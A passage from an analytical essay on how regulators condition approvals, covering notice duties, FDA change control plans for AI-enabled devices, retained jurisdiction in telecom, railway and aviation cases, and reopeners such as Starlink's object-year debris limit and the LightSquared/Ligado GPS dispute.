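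A requirement to seek approval also restricts firms less when the agency grants approval readily. Fintech and Digital Assets' *OCC Continues to Move Digital Assets Into the Banking System* (2025) describes how the OCC widened the range of cryptocurrency activities that national banks may begin without its non-objection during 2025. This general policy change was separate from the conditions in individual charters, but an agency that has become comfortable with an activity will probably also approve it quickly in a changed business plan.

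### Kalshi's sports contracts

Kalshi runs an exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, approved it as an exchange in 2020, but that approval did not settle which contracts it could list. Under a procedure called self-certification, an exchange can declare that a new contract complies with the law and open it for trading as soon as the next business day. Kalshi used this procedure to begin listing sports contracts in January 2025.

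Like a bank entering a new line of business, Kalshi had to notify its regulator. The bank must wait until the OCC responds, but an exchange like Kalshi can start trading a contract if the CFTC doesn't respond. The CFTC can open a 90-day review and find the contract contrary to the public interest, but people may be trading it during the review. Under a proposal the CFTC published in June 2026, trading could still begin before a review was finished. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* pointed out that an exchange could still list a contract that the agency later rejected, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted that a review would count as concluded if the agency issued no adverse order.

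The market grew very quickly. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts total trading on registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in all of 2025. In November 2026 alone, Kalshi handled $20.1 billion, including $11.7 billion in sports, according to an analyst's figures quoted in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). The two counts may use different methods. Across the industry, trading in sports contracts slightly exceeded the amount Americans bet with online sportsbooks that month.

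States that license sports betting regard these contracts as unlicensed gambling. Kalshi and the CFTC reply that they are swaps, a type of derivative that Congress placed under the CFTC's exclusive control. By late 2026 the federal appeals courts disagreed. The Third Circuit had ruled for Kalshi against New Jersey. The Ninth Circuit had sided with Nevada and then with two Native American tribes in California, and the Sixth Circuit had ruled unanimously for Ohio and Tennessee (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). In late October Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to block the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck (2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*) counted three petitions before the Supreme Court in early November and expected the justices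 to take up the question.

On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule that permits most sports contracts. Its old rule had prohibited contracts involving gaming, and the Ninth Circuit had read that as a complete ban. The new rule still treats some contracts as contrary to the public interest, including those on player injuries, referees' decisions and school sports. It takes effect 60 days after publication. Kalshi's lawyer has told the Ninth Circuit that the new rule removes a main ground for the Nevada decision.

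The CFTC changed its mind about Kalshi early on, so the company's growth does not fully explain why the agency didn't stop it. The CFTC rejected Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress in 2023 and lost in court, then dropped its appeal in May 2025 after a new president took office (Mayer Brown, 2026). By 2026 it was suing states on the industry's side. Kalshi's dependence on sports, which made up 91 per cent of its volume at the start of 2026, may have played some part. But even if a clause had required Kalshi to wait for the CFTC's consent, the agency would probably have given it.

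The same review power had worked in 2021, when the CFTC had different leadership and another exchange, ErisX, withdrew a set of proposed American football contracts during the agency's review. The power to stop a new contract mattered when an exchange expected the agency to use it. Self-certification then made the agency's change of attitude matter much more, because a business worth billions could grow without any official having to sign an approval. State regulators objected, but they had no say in the procedure and could only go to court.

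### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has a procedure for changes to the product itself. Normally the maker of a medical device must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for devices that use AI, whose makers may want to retrain them whenever new data come in. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without applying again. The agency's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued that August.

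A plan has to describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It may cover retraining a program on more scans to make it more accurate, making it work with another model of scanner, or, with suitable tests, a limited extension to a group of patients. A new intended use generally needs a new application, and so does a significant change that the plan doesn't describe. If a permitted change fails its test, the maker can't release it under the plan.

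If the maker of the insulin program had submitted a plan for its self-adjusting formula, the FDA could have required a trial showing no more cases of dangerously low blood sugar than under the old formula, counted from the first day of use. Such a trial would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, which occurred in the first few weeks.

These plans cover only foreseen changes because the FDA approves each change by judging its description and its test, and nobody can write a test for a change they haven't thought of. The plans can still help indirectly with unforeseen changes, because an agency that doesn't have to review every routine update has more time for applications that fall outside the plans.

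### Limiting uses, controlling supply or requiring notice

Limiting an approval to named uses works best when the holder chooses the use, as a trust bank does when it decides whether to take deposits. For a drug or any other product that customers can use for other purposes, the limit mainly restricts advertising. It is still worth having because it slows the spread of new uses and gives prosecutors a rule to enforce, but a regulator that relies on it alone will often find that people have already adopted unapproved uses.

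Control of supply is stronger when the regulator already knows of a serious hazard that will follow the product from one use to another. This control needs a point that every customer must pass through, a fact that someone can check there, and a person who is willing to refuse. The early fentanyl programme had the first but was weak on the other two. A developer that hosts its own AI model has such a point, but nobody does once people can download the model. Controlling supply inconveniences everyone, including the patients the drug was meant for, so regulators should probably keep this method for severe risks.

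A duty to give notice comes closest to solving the original problem, since it can alert the regulator to a use that neither side had imagined. The holder should have to wait for an answer when the new use could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. For smaller changes, it makes more sense to let the holder proceed after a short period, and an approved plan can cover routine updates. If every change had to wait for an answer, the agency would spend its time on trivial requests and firms would put off useful improvements.

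The usual notice clause covers only what the holder decides to do. The clause could also require the holder to report new uses it finds among its customers. The maker of the insulin program might have noticed pumps delivering doses small enough for a newborn long before the agency heard about it from a hospital. But even if Celgene had reported every myeloma patient to the FDA, the agency would still have needed clinical trials to learn about the clots.

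## Retained jurisdiction: the power to change the terms later

A regulator that learns of a new use through a notice duty may need terms that the approval doesn't contain. Retained jurisdiction, the general power to change or add terms later, lets it write them even if nobody foresaw the problem. The regulator only has to show that the new terms meet a broad standard, such as the public interest.

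An agency can use a reopener only when the event it names occurs. If the insulin program's licence had a reopener set at twenty hospital admissions a month for low blood sugar, the agency could not use it to protect newborns whom the program had not yet harmed, but it could use retained jurisdiction to do so.

An ordinary rule covers a whole class of firms and often applies only to later applicants. In 2001 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railways, adopted tougher merger rules that added requirements on competition and service, among other things (Surface Transportation Board, 2026). The rules changed what later applicants had to prove but did not affect completed mergers.

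### Radio licences

Under American law, radio licensees don't own the airwaves. Section 301 of the Communications Act lets people use channels for limited periods under federal licences, and a licence creates no right beyond its terms. Under section 304, every applicant must give up any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. A firm that has built a business on a frequency therefore can't argue that its investment entitles it to keep using that frequency.

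Section 316 lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) modify a licence, temporarily or for the rest of its term, if it judges that the change will promote the public interest. According to the text published by FindLaw, the FCC must first give the holder written notice with reasons and at least 30 days to protest. It may shorten the protest period when safety of life or property is involved. Other licensees may also protest if they think the change would affect their own licences. If the dispute goes to a hearing, the FCC generally bears the burden of proof.

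According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, until 1983 a licence holder could ask for a public hearing before the FCC changed its licence. Congress replaced that with a right to protest, which gives holders less protection but lets the FCC change licences more quickly.

Courts have read the power broadly. In *Peoples Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1953), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could modify a licence without an application from the holder, since otherwise licensees could block much of the agency's regulation. The same court has since read "modify" to exclude fundamental changes to a licence. It discussed this limit but ruled for the FCC both when television stations had to switch to digital broadcasting (*Community Television v. FCC*, 2000) and when mobile operators had to carry data for rivals' customers (*Cellco Partnership v. FCC*, 2012).

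The FCC also won a harder case. In 2020 it ordered satellite companies to leave 300 of the 500 megahertz they used in the C-band. In *PSSI Global Services v. FCC* (2020), the court held that this was not a fundamental change because the companies could provide much the same service with the remaining 200. The FCC had also made the move attractive by requiring the mobile operators that took over the frequencies to pay the satellite companies' moving costs, plus up to $9.7 billion for leaving early. Mobile operators bid about $81 billion for the frequencies. Few regulators have an asset so valuable that a new holder would pay the old one to leave, so the case is better evidence of the FCC's legal power than of what another agency could afford to do.

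Changing licence terms can take the FCC many years, even when it succeeds. In 2004 it ordered frequencies rearranged because Nextel's mobile network was disrupting police and fire radios. It planned to finish in three years, but thousands of radio systems had to be retuned or replaced, and the FCC did not declare the work complete until 2021.

### The AT&T decree

The best-known example of retained jurisdiction in telecom is Judge Harold Greene's authority over the AT&T antitrust settlement. AT&T had owned most of the country's local telephone companies and the main long-distance network. It agreed to give up the local companies to settle the case, and Greene approved the settlement in August 1982. In January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional groups.

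The decree barred these groups from offering long-distance or information services, making telephone equipment, and entering nearly any business outside telephony. Each still had a local monopoly, and the Justice Department feared that the companies would favour their own services over those of rivals that needed the same lines. The court kept the power to lift a restriction if a company showed there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. Although the decree was a court judgment rather than an approval, it put the companies in much the same position as the trust banks that need the OCC's non-objection.

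The companies began requesting waivers almost at once. In July 1984 Greene told them to apply to the Justice Department first, and he limited their outside businesses to 10 per cent of net revenue. He then granted dozens of waivers, for businesses such as property and equipment leasing. In 1987 he dropped the ban on non-telephone businesses altogether.

Information services were harder because the category kept growing. When the parties wrote the decree, few households had a use for a computer connected to a telephone line. By 1987 the companies wanted to offer voicemail, electronic mail and access to databases. Greene kept the general ban that year, but in 1988 he let them offer voicemail and carry other firms' information services. They still could not provide the information themselves. Newspaper publishers feared losing advertising and fought to keep that restriction.

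An appeals court ruled in 1990 that Greene had applied too strict a test to the ban on information services, since neither the Justice Department nor AT&T opposed lifting it. He lifted the ban in July 1991, with obvious reluctance. The bans on long-distance service and manufacturing remained, and by then a waiver request could take years to get through the department and the court.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree. A regional company now had to satisfy a 14-point checklist for opening its local network before it could offer long-distance service to its local customers, and the FCC had 90 days to decide each application. The fixed list and deadline made the process more predictable, but the FCC still rejected several applications before approving the first, for New York, in December 1999.

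Greene had great leverage throughout, because the companies could not start a forbidden business without his approval. But the decree forbade so much that he spent twelve years deciding which products seven large companies could sell. The economist Jerry Hausman, who had done work for telephone companies, estimated that voice messaging was worth about $1.3 billion to American consumers in 1994. Even if the true figure was half that, years of delay were expensive. The estimate leaves out one possible benefit of the restrictions, which may have protected competition in long-distance service.

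### Railway mergers

The Surface Transportation Board took a much lighter approach to the merger of Union Pacific (UP) and Southern Pacific, which it approved in August 1996. It gave rival railways rights to run trains over some of the merged company's track. According to its *Houston/Gulf Coast Oversight* (1998), the Board also set a five-year oversight period to check whether its conditions had "effectively addressed the competitive issues", and kept the power to add more if they had not.

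The first serious problem was a breakdown in service in the summer of 1997, when trains jammed the lines around Houston and delays spread across the western United States. Some Colorado coal mines had to stockpile coal or close, and petrochemical producers reported losing more than $20 million a month, according to High Country News' *Feds will re-examine rail service in the West*. On 27 October the Board issued its first oversight decision, in which it found no evidence so far that the merger had harmed competition. The same day it held a twelve-hour hearing on the service crisis, with over 60 witnesses.

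Four days later the Board acted under a different power, a federal statute that lets it issue emergency service orders to any railway, merged or not, for up to 270 days. The Surface Transportation Board (1997) let Houston shippers suspend their UP contracts and use the much smaller Texas Mexican Railway (Tex Mex) instead. It also gave Tex Mex temporary rights over 118.8 miles of track south of the city and made UP report more data. It avoided more intrusive measures so as not to impede UP's recovery plan.

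Some shippers and officials wanted permanent changes. The Railroad Commission of Texas asked the Surface Transportation Board to make UP transfer several properties to other railways, and early in 1998 the Board refused. The Board thought the region had too little track and yard space, and that new owners or more railways would probably make the congestion worse. It told UP to submit a plan for expanding capacity, and in May UP proposed to invest $1.4 billion over five years.

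In March the Board opened a separate oversight case on the Houston area, this time using the jurisdiction it had kept in the merger approval. Tex Mex, Kansas City Southern, the Texas commission and several industry groups asked for a neutral company to switch and dispatch trains, and for UP to sell a line and a yard. But the Board would grant major changes only on the same type of evidence it required for a competing proposal in a merger case. It also asked whether market power from the merger had contributed to the service failure. In December it refused the main structural demands.

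Railway Gazette's *Alice in Texas* reported that the Board had already lifted the emergency order on 31 July, while admitting that UP had not restored normal service on every route. Two years later UP sold Tex Mex a line at Rosenberg by private agreement, apparently the line the Board had declined to make UP sell. According to GovCon (2000), the deal also expanded the track rights that Tex Mex had received as a merger condition.

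The Surface Transportation Board may well have been right about Houston. In a later annual review, it agreed with the Department of Transportation that service appeared normal and competition vigorous. But the Board had designed its oversight to detect a loss of competition, and the shippers' problem had been stalled trains. To get a lasting remedy, they had to link the stalled trains to market power.

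The Board wrote broader terms in March 2023, when it approved the merger that created Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC). The oversight period is seven years, compared with five for earlier large mergers, according to Trains' *Regulators approve Canadian Pacific-Kansas City Southern merger*. The Surface Transportation Board's *STB Approves CP/KCS Merger With Conditions and Extended Oversight Period* (2023) explains that the period covers three years for combining the railways and four afterwards, and that the Board may extend it. CPKC must report on service, competition and train lengths, and must produce a plan to fix its service if performance falls below certain thresholds. The Board also said it was ready to issue further orders if, for example, traffic grew more than forecast and caused problems.

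In September 2025, two railways asked the Surface Transportation Board to intervene. UP had been sending trains of up to 11,000 feet onto a CPKC-operated line between Louisiana and Mississippi, and CPKC had set a limit of 8,500 feet. Norfolk Southern, whose freight the trains carried, complained of delays and broken promises. The Board refused both requests in March 2026 (Surface Transportation Board, 2026). It found that its condition on keeping routes open did not cover this freight, and that delays in a UP yard were not clear evidence of worse service on CPKC's line.

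By then Norfolk Southern had got much of what it wanted. On the day Norfolk Southern complained, CPKC offered to accept one longer train a day if Norfolk Southern paid part of the added cost, and the first one ran three days later. CPKC made the offer at a meeting of the line's joint owners, so Norfolk Southern might have received it without writing to the Board.

A specific condition can remain useful long after general oversight ends. In July 2025 the Surface Transportation Board (2025) confirmed that Kansas City Southern could still move certain grain over UP's track to the ports of Houston and Galveston, under a 1988 contract connected with an earlier UP merger. Because the right was already in writing, the railroad didn't have to persuade the Board to create a new one.

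The Board's next big decision is whether to let UP buy Norfolk Southern, which would create a railway of more than 50,000 miles across 43 states. The Board rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026. It accepted a revised one in May, asked for more information, and restarted the case in August without ruling on its merits, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026). In September it denied motions to throw the application out (Progressive Railroading's *STB denies motions seeking summary denial of UP-NS merger*). Final briefs are due in May 2027, and Franz (2026) expects a ruling in late summer 2027 at the earliest.

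In July, while the application was on hold, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern (2026) offered customers new protections on prices and service, with oversight. They say these go further than the protections in any earlier rail merger. That claim is partly salesmanship, but the timing makes sense because the Board can still refuse the merger and customers can still ask it to.

### Aircraft already in service

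The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate to the manufacturer. If the FAA later finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive may require an inspection, a new part or a limit on how pilots fly the aircraft. It binds everyone who operates that type, whatever the original certificate said, and each flight that breaks it is a separate violation.

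A directive is legally a rule, so the FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments before issuing one. In practice, a directive functions as retained jurisdiction because it changes the terms for a product already in use. If the danger is urgent, the FAA can skip the comment period and send an emergency directive straight to operators. If the fix requires a new design, the manufacturer must submit one for approval.

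Boeing's 787 shows how quickly this can happen. The FAA certified it in 2011 after writing special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries, which existing rules did not adequately cover. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in an empty 787 at Boston airport. Nine days later another battery failed on a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded American 787s the same day by emergency directive, and let them fly again in April with a redesigned battery system. The disruption was small because only six 787s were registered in the United States at the time.

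Most directives are less dramatic. An airline may have months to inspect a bracket, and it can propose another way of making the aircraft safe. The FAA issues several hundred directives in a typical year, so airlines plan for them and few people outside the industry notice. But a directive works only if the FAA has diagnosed the problem correctly. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive about how pilots should respond, but it did not prevent the second crash.

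### Why some powers lie idle

The FAA uses its reserved power constantly because it can require small changes. The Board's power was no weaker on paper, and it used small remedies for the emergency in Houston. But the permanent remedies before it would have reorganized a railway that half the country was waiting on. In the terms of the withdrawal rule, D was already very high, and the Board believed that acting would also increase H.

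It also matters who has to wait while the regulator decides. The regional telephone companies could not enter a forbidden business while Greene considered a request, so they kept sending him requests and he had to keep answering. UP could keep running its railway while the Board considered complaints, so the shippers had to gather evidence and argue for a change. A regulator will probably end up managing part of an approval holder's business if it makes the holder wait, but it may never use its power if it lets the holder carry on.

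Specialised information also helps. Airlines and manufacturers must report many kinds of defect to the FAA, and engineers can often trace a cracked part to its cause. The Board received weekly data on train movements during the crisis, but could not tell from them whether the merger, a shortage of track or bad management was to blame.

### Favouritism

A power broad enough to deal with any surprise also lets a regulator reward its friends and punish its critics. A regulator can justify almost any condition as being in the "public interest", and a firm that needs the regulator's goodwill may comply without contesting it. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised remarks by the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that the agency could act against stations that carried his show. Nexstar, a station owner seeking FCC approval for a merger, dropped the show the same day,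 and ABC suspended it for nearly a week. Carr denied that he had threatened anyone's licence.

Section 316 includes the usual safeguards of written reasons, time to protest, a burden of proof on the agency and later review by a court. These make it harder to single out one holder without good reason. A rule of equal treatment also helps. In 1998 Cemex, a cement company in Texas, asked the Surface Transportation Board to let a second railway serve its plant because Union Pacific was not moving enough of its freight. The Board refused that July, partly because the second railway had not shown that it could also serve Cemex's competitors, and relief would have given Cemex an immediate advantage (*Rail Service in the Western United States*, 1998).

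Procedure takes time, though, and rivals can exploit the delay. Newspaper publishers were entitled to oppose the telephone companies before Judge Greene, but each month of argument also kept a competitor out of their market. Emergency powers can shorten the delay. The Surface Transportation Board issued an emergency order against UP in 2022, two days after a poultry producer asked for help, and later cited it in a decision on its emergency rules. Because such an order expires, it does less damage if it is wrong.

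None of these safeguards protects a firm from a threat that never becomes an order. ABC had no FCC decision to appeal, and the agency never had to write down reasons that a court could review. If regulators could change a licence only on narrower grounds, a threatened firm would be more confident of winning in court. But regulators would also be less able to respond to surprises, so a regulator might sensibly keep a broad power for temporary safety measures and accept a stricter test for permanent ones.

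## Reopeners: events named in advance that bring the terms back for review

A firm subject to retained jurisdiction can't tell when the regulator will use it. A reopener reduces this uncertainty by naming in advance an event that will trigger a review. The firm can estimate how likely that event is before it invests, and it will find it harder to accuse the regulator of inventing a reason to intervene.

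### The parts of a reopener

A useful reopener needs a trigger, someone to check whether it has occurred, an immediate consequence, and a rule about who must justify the next step. A trigger of twenty hospital admissions a month would not have been enough for the insulin program's regulator, because nobody had a duty to report admissions. The clause would also have had to require the maker or the hospitals to count and report them.

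The pressure on the holder depends on what happens as soon as the trigger is met and who has to prove their case. If the trigger only starts a review, the maker can keep using the new formula while the agency gathers evidence, much as Union Pacific kept running trains. If the maker must restore the old formula at once and prove the new one safe before using it again, delay hurts the maker instead of the patients. A false alarm then does more harm, so the measurement has to be more reliable.

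Triggers also vary in precision. Radio licences often forbid "harmful interference", which American rules define as interference that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades another radio service. This definition covers unforeseen causes, but engineers who agree on the measurements can still disagree about whether the interference is serious enough to qualify.

The Congressional Research Service's *The FCC-Approved Ligado Network and Potential Technical Issues* describes how the FCC and the Defense Department used different standards in a long dispute over the Global Positioning System (GPS) and the company Ligado. The FCC looked at whether GPS receivers still performed properly. The Defense Department and much of the GPS industry preferred a threshold of a 1-decibel change, equivalent to a rise of about 26 per cent in background noise.

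A receiver may work well after a 1-decibel change, so a numerical trigger can halt a harmless service. A performance test measures something closer to the harm, but the result varies by device and may come after users have lost accuracy. According to Next TV's *FCC Approves Ligado Terrestrial Broadband Service*, the GPS industry's trade group favoured the number because it was predictable. With a number, the two sides have to settle most of their argument before approval, when changing the design is cheaper.

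### LightSquared's missing letter

In 2004 the FCC let a satellite phone company, later called LightSquared, add ground transmitters to its network. GPS receivers pick up extremely weak satellite signals on neighbouring frequencies, and one worry was that LightSquared's transmissions would spill into the GPS band. According to the FCC, the company and a GPS industry group jointly reported in August 2009 that they had resolved that problem.

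But many GPS receivers pick up strong signals from outside their own band, so a nearby tower can overwhelm them even if none of its signal spills into that band. Engineers call this overload. The GPS group raised it in a related FCC proceeding in September 2010, and again that December. A reopener written in 2009 would probably have covered spillover but not overload.

By then LightSquared was planning a national mobile network. It wanted its wholesale customers to be able to sell phones that didn't use the satellite, but an FCC rule prohibited this. The FCC waived the rule on 26 January 2011, on condition that LightSquared first deal with the GPS problem. The company had to help organise a working group with the GPS industry, file monthly progress reports, and submit final results by 15 June. It could not start commercial service under the waiver until the FCC had consulted the National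 Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which represents federal users of radio, and sent a letter saying that the concerns were resolved.

This was a precondition, since the network had not yet opened, but it had all the parts of a good reopener. The FCC decided whether the problem was solved, and LightSquared had to wait and make the case for going ahead. The company had offered to accept these terms because it was confident of a quick solution.

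The FCC never sent the letter. Tests found that LightSquared's signal interfered with GPS receivers. According to the timeline in UNOOSA's *LightSquared (LSQ) proposed 4G Broadband Network*, NTIA concluded on 14 February 2012 that no remedy would both resolve the interference and leave LightSquared with an adequate commercial network. The FCC proposed to cancel the waiver the next day, and LightSquared filed for bankruptcy in May.

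The FCC could refuse without disrupting service because LightSquared had no customers on the ground network. In the withdrawal rule's terms, D was close to zero. The refusal hurt investors much more, because LightSquared had spent $600 million on a new satellite and agreed to pay another operator $337.5 million to help rearrange their frequencies. In 2010 the FCC had also pushed the company to build quickly by requiring the network to cover 100 million people by the end of 2012, but another condition kept the network from opening.

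### Ligado's second approval

The company came out of bankruptcy, took the name Ligado and applied again, proposing a weaker signal. The FCC approved the new plan in April 2020. Ligado had to leave 23 megahertz empty between its ground transmissions and the GPS band, and limit each base station to about 10 watts. It also had to tell government agencies and industry where its base stations were, monitor their power continuously, and shut sites down quickly if credible reports of interference justified it.

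Many of these terms would have bound Ligado after it began operating. Aviation groups, including the trade association NATA (2020), complained that the conditions shifted much of the work of preventing interference onto aviation. NTIA asked the FCC to require more testing before Ligado operated anywhere, which would have restored something like the 2011 precondition.

In January 2021 Congress made Ligado's service more dependent on decisions by the Defense Department. It also commissioned an outside review, released in September 2022 as the National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023). The reviewers expected most ordinary GPS receivers to work without significant harmful interference, but thought some high-precision ones were vulnerable. They found that neither the 1-decibel test nor device-by-device measurement of position errors effectively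 addressed the risk. They also doubted that some of the FCC's remedies were practical for the military at a reasonable cost and speed. Ligado's ground service has not opened.

In October 2023 Ligado sued the government for compensation. It says the Defense Department uses its frequencies and that several agencies refused the cooperation it needed to meet its licence conditions. In *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (Taranto, 2026), a federal appeals court let the case continue but did not decide whether Ligado owns anything the government could take. The opinion raises the possibility that Ligado has no protected right until it meets its conditions, while Ligado Networks (2026) argues that its right does not depend on them.

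Ligado went bankrupt again in January 2025. It now plans to let AST SpaceMobile run 96 satellites on its frequencies (Bloomberg Law, *Inmarsat Must Support Ligado L-Band FCC Bid, Third Circuit Rules*, 2026). Its claim against the government has reached $50 billion. In October 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that spectrum licences carry no property rights (Neenan, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*, 2026).

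The 2011 precondition clearly protected the FCC. The 2020 approval is a poor test of continuing conditions because the service they were meant to control never started. Some of its terms also worked as preconditions, and these depended on agencies that had opposed the approval. Ligado doesn't seem to claim that the order required those agencies to cooperate. In effect, the FCC let these agencies delay the service indefinitely. It might have avoided this by giving each agency a deadline to answer and deciding the matter itself if the deadline passed.

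The downside is harder to judge. GPS users avoided a real risk, at least in 2012, but mobile users got nothing from 30 megahertz of useful spectrum. Investors may also demand more before backing the next company. Broadband Breakfast's *Judges Weigh Whether Spectrum Licenses Create Property Rights* reports a similar warning from the trade group USTelecom, which says carriers would build less if their licences gave them no property right against other agencies. USTelecom's members would benefit if the court agreed, but the hold-up problem makes the warning somewhat plausible.

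### Starlink's hundred object-years

SpaceX asked to launch 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2022) allowed 7,500 and deferred a decision on the rest. Via Satellite (2022) reported that the FCC wanted the smaller number partly so it could keep monitoring the system as it grew.

A satellite that can no longer manoeuvre may hit something before it falls back to Earth, and the debris may hit other satellites. The FCC adopted a limit proposed by LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit. SpaceX estimates how many years each failed satellite will stay in orbit after the failure and adds up the estimates. If the total exceeds 100 "object-years", SpaceX must stop launching more satellites.

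Suppose 15 satellites fail at 530 kilometres and take four years each to fall. Another 12 fail at 480 kilometres and take two and a half years, and 50 fail at 350 kilometres and take about five weeks, or a tenth of a year. The total is

15 × 4 + 12 × 2.5 + 50 × 0.1 = 95

Two more failures at 530 kilometres would bring the total to 103 and stop the launches. But if all 79 satellites had failed at 350 kilometres, the total would be only 7.9. The limit therefore gives SpaceX a reason to fly lower, where a failed satellite is dangerous for less time.

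A cumulative total also grows with time. If SpaceX replaced 3,000 satellites a year, and 0.2 per cent of them failed and stayed in orbit for two years each, the total would grow by 12 object-years annually and pass the limit in the ninth year, even if reliability did not decline. A review at that point might be sensible, but passing the limit would not mean that anything had changed.

SpaceX seems never to have reached the limit. In January 2026 the FCC reviewed the performance of the satellites already in orbit and approved another 7,500, even though SpaceX had not yet tested the upgraded design in orbit. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) kept the limit of 100 and the reports every six months. The limit appears to cover the whole second generation, so at any given altitude it now allows half the previous failure rate. The FCC also let SpaceX move satellites from around 530 kilometres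 to around 480, which makes the limit easier to meet.

The 2026 terms also make the next step clearer. Launches would stop until the FCC approved a new debris plan from SpaceX, whereas the 2022 order would have stopped them during a review of what caused the failures and whether SpaceX could prevent more. Existing customers would keep their service throughout, so the FCC could enforce the limit without much disruption.

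The same licence has two reopeners for radio interference. One is part of a waiver that lets SpaceX exceed the usual limits on signal strength within the United States. The other protects certain federal systems.

| Trigger | Who decides it has happened | What SpaceX must do at once | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 object-years | SpaceX calculates the total and reports it | Stop launching more satellites | SpaceX needs FCC approval for a new debris plan |
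| Harmful interference under the waiver | The FCC's Space Bureau | Return to the usual limits | The FCC revokes the waiver if the problem continues |
| Harmful interference to a federal system | The affected agency, in a documented report | Stop the operation causing it | SpaceX settles the problem with the agency |

The interference clauses use the same vague phrase that caused so much trouble for Ligado, but they specify that the Space Bureau decides. SpaceX could dispute the Bureau's finding, but it would have to obey the usual limits during the dispute.

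The object-year limit relies on SpaceX's own figures. A satellite that fails in early June may not appear in a report until the end of December. Other organisations also track satellites, so SpaceX would have trouble hiding many failures for long.

The FCC probably has more leverage over SpaceX from the 14,988 satellites it still hasn't approved, because it can refuse the next batch even if the second-generation failure total stays at 99. But SpaceX can also grow through a separate constellation of 15,000 satellites that connect directly to phones, which the FCC approved in October 2026, according to SatNews (2026). Failures in that constellation don't count toward the second-generation total.

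### C-band and aircraft altimeters

In February 2020 the FCC decided to auction frequencies between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz, part of the C-band, for 5G mobile service. Aircraft altimeters, which pilots depend on to land in poor visibility, measure height by bouncing radio waves of 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz off the ground.

The FCC knew that 5G might interfere with altimeters. It judged that power limits and the 220-megahertz gap would protect well-designed altimeters, and encouraged the aviation industry to study the question further. In October RTCA, an aviation standards body, reported a major risk of harmful interference. The FCC opened the auction in December anyway. Mobile operators bid $81 billion for licences with no clause on who would have to change what if RTCA turned out to be right.

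AT&T and Verizon planned to switch on their 5G networks on 5 December 2021. After the FAA warned of possible interference, they postponed the launch by a month and offered to reduce power near airports. The FAA had no authority over mobile networks, so on 7 December it issued airworthiness directives prohibiting some low-visibility landings wherever it identified a risk from 5G.

In January the carriers agreed to delay another two weeks, and then left some towers near airports switched off. Several foreign airlines still cancelled flights when the service began on 19 January. Over the next two years the carriers kept voluntary limits around airports while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters. In May 2023 the FAA ordered airlines to have, by February 2024, altimeters that could tolerate the signals. The carriers promised to keep some protections at 188 airports until 2028.

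The FCC could have used its general power to modify the licences, but companies that had just paid billions would probably have fought it. A reopener might have required lower power near runways if tests showed wrong readings at permitted signal levels, and specified who would pay for the filters. Bidders would have offered somewhat less, but they and the airlines would have known what to expect.

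But to write the clause, the FCC and the FAA would have had to agree on a test, and they disagreed about the danger itself. They might have argued for another year before the auction. The delay could still have been worthwhile, because carriers had not yet paid for the licences or built the towers.

Congress has since ordered the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz more of the C-band by July 2027, closer to the frequencies altimeters use. In November 2025 the FCC proposed offering as much as 180 megahertz. A block of that size starting where the existing one ends would shrink the gap between the C-band licensees and the altimeters' frequencies from 220 megahertz to 40.

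This time the agencies are trying to deal with the altimeters first. In January 2026 the FAA proposed new performance standards, with the first deadlines between 2029 and 2032, and estimated the cost at about $4.5 billion. Bidders can therefore learn of the likely delay before they make an offer. Aircraft owners still face a large bill, and the timetable would not help with a problem that both agencies had missed.

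### Triggers for the unexpected

A specific trigger can cover only the kinds of event that someone has imagined. The FCC had imagined the altimeter problem and could have written a clause for it, but in 2009 nobody seems to have been thinking about overload. A licence could try to cover unimagined events with more general triggers, such as growth, a high failure rate or an unexpected result.

Growth is a reasonable sign that old assumptions need checking. The FCC could have required LightSquared to return for review before building more than a thousand base stations. GPS makers would then have had a reason to re-examine the whole plan, even if no one had thought of overload. The company's waiver request happened to prompt a similar review. But reviewers can't tell from growth alone what to look for, and a company can stay just below the threshold.

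The object-year limit shows the value of counting failures, because it applies whether a satellite fails from a solar storm or a bad valve. But it doesn't cover harm from satellites that work properly. Satellites that burn up on re-entry leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere, which some scientists worry could damage the ozone layer. A satellite that SpaceX disposes of on schedule adds nothing to the object-year total. SpaceX must report re-entries to the FCC, but no number of re-entries triggers a review.

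A regulator can detect surprises by asking the holder to write down what it expects and reopening the terms if the results differ. The insulin program's maker could state the range of doses it expects for adults. Doses far below that range would alert the agency that the program was being used on newborns, even if nobody had foreseen its use in hospitals. The maker would be tempted to state a very wide range, so the agency would have to challenge that range before approving the product.

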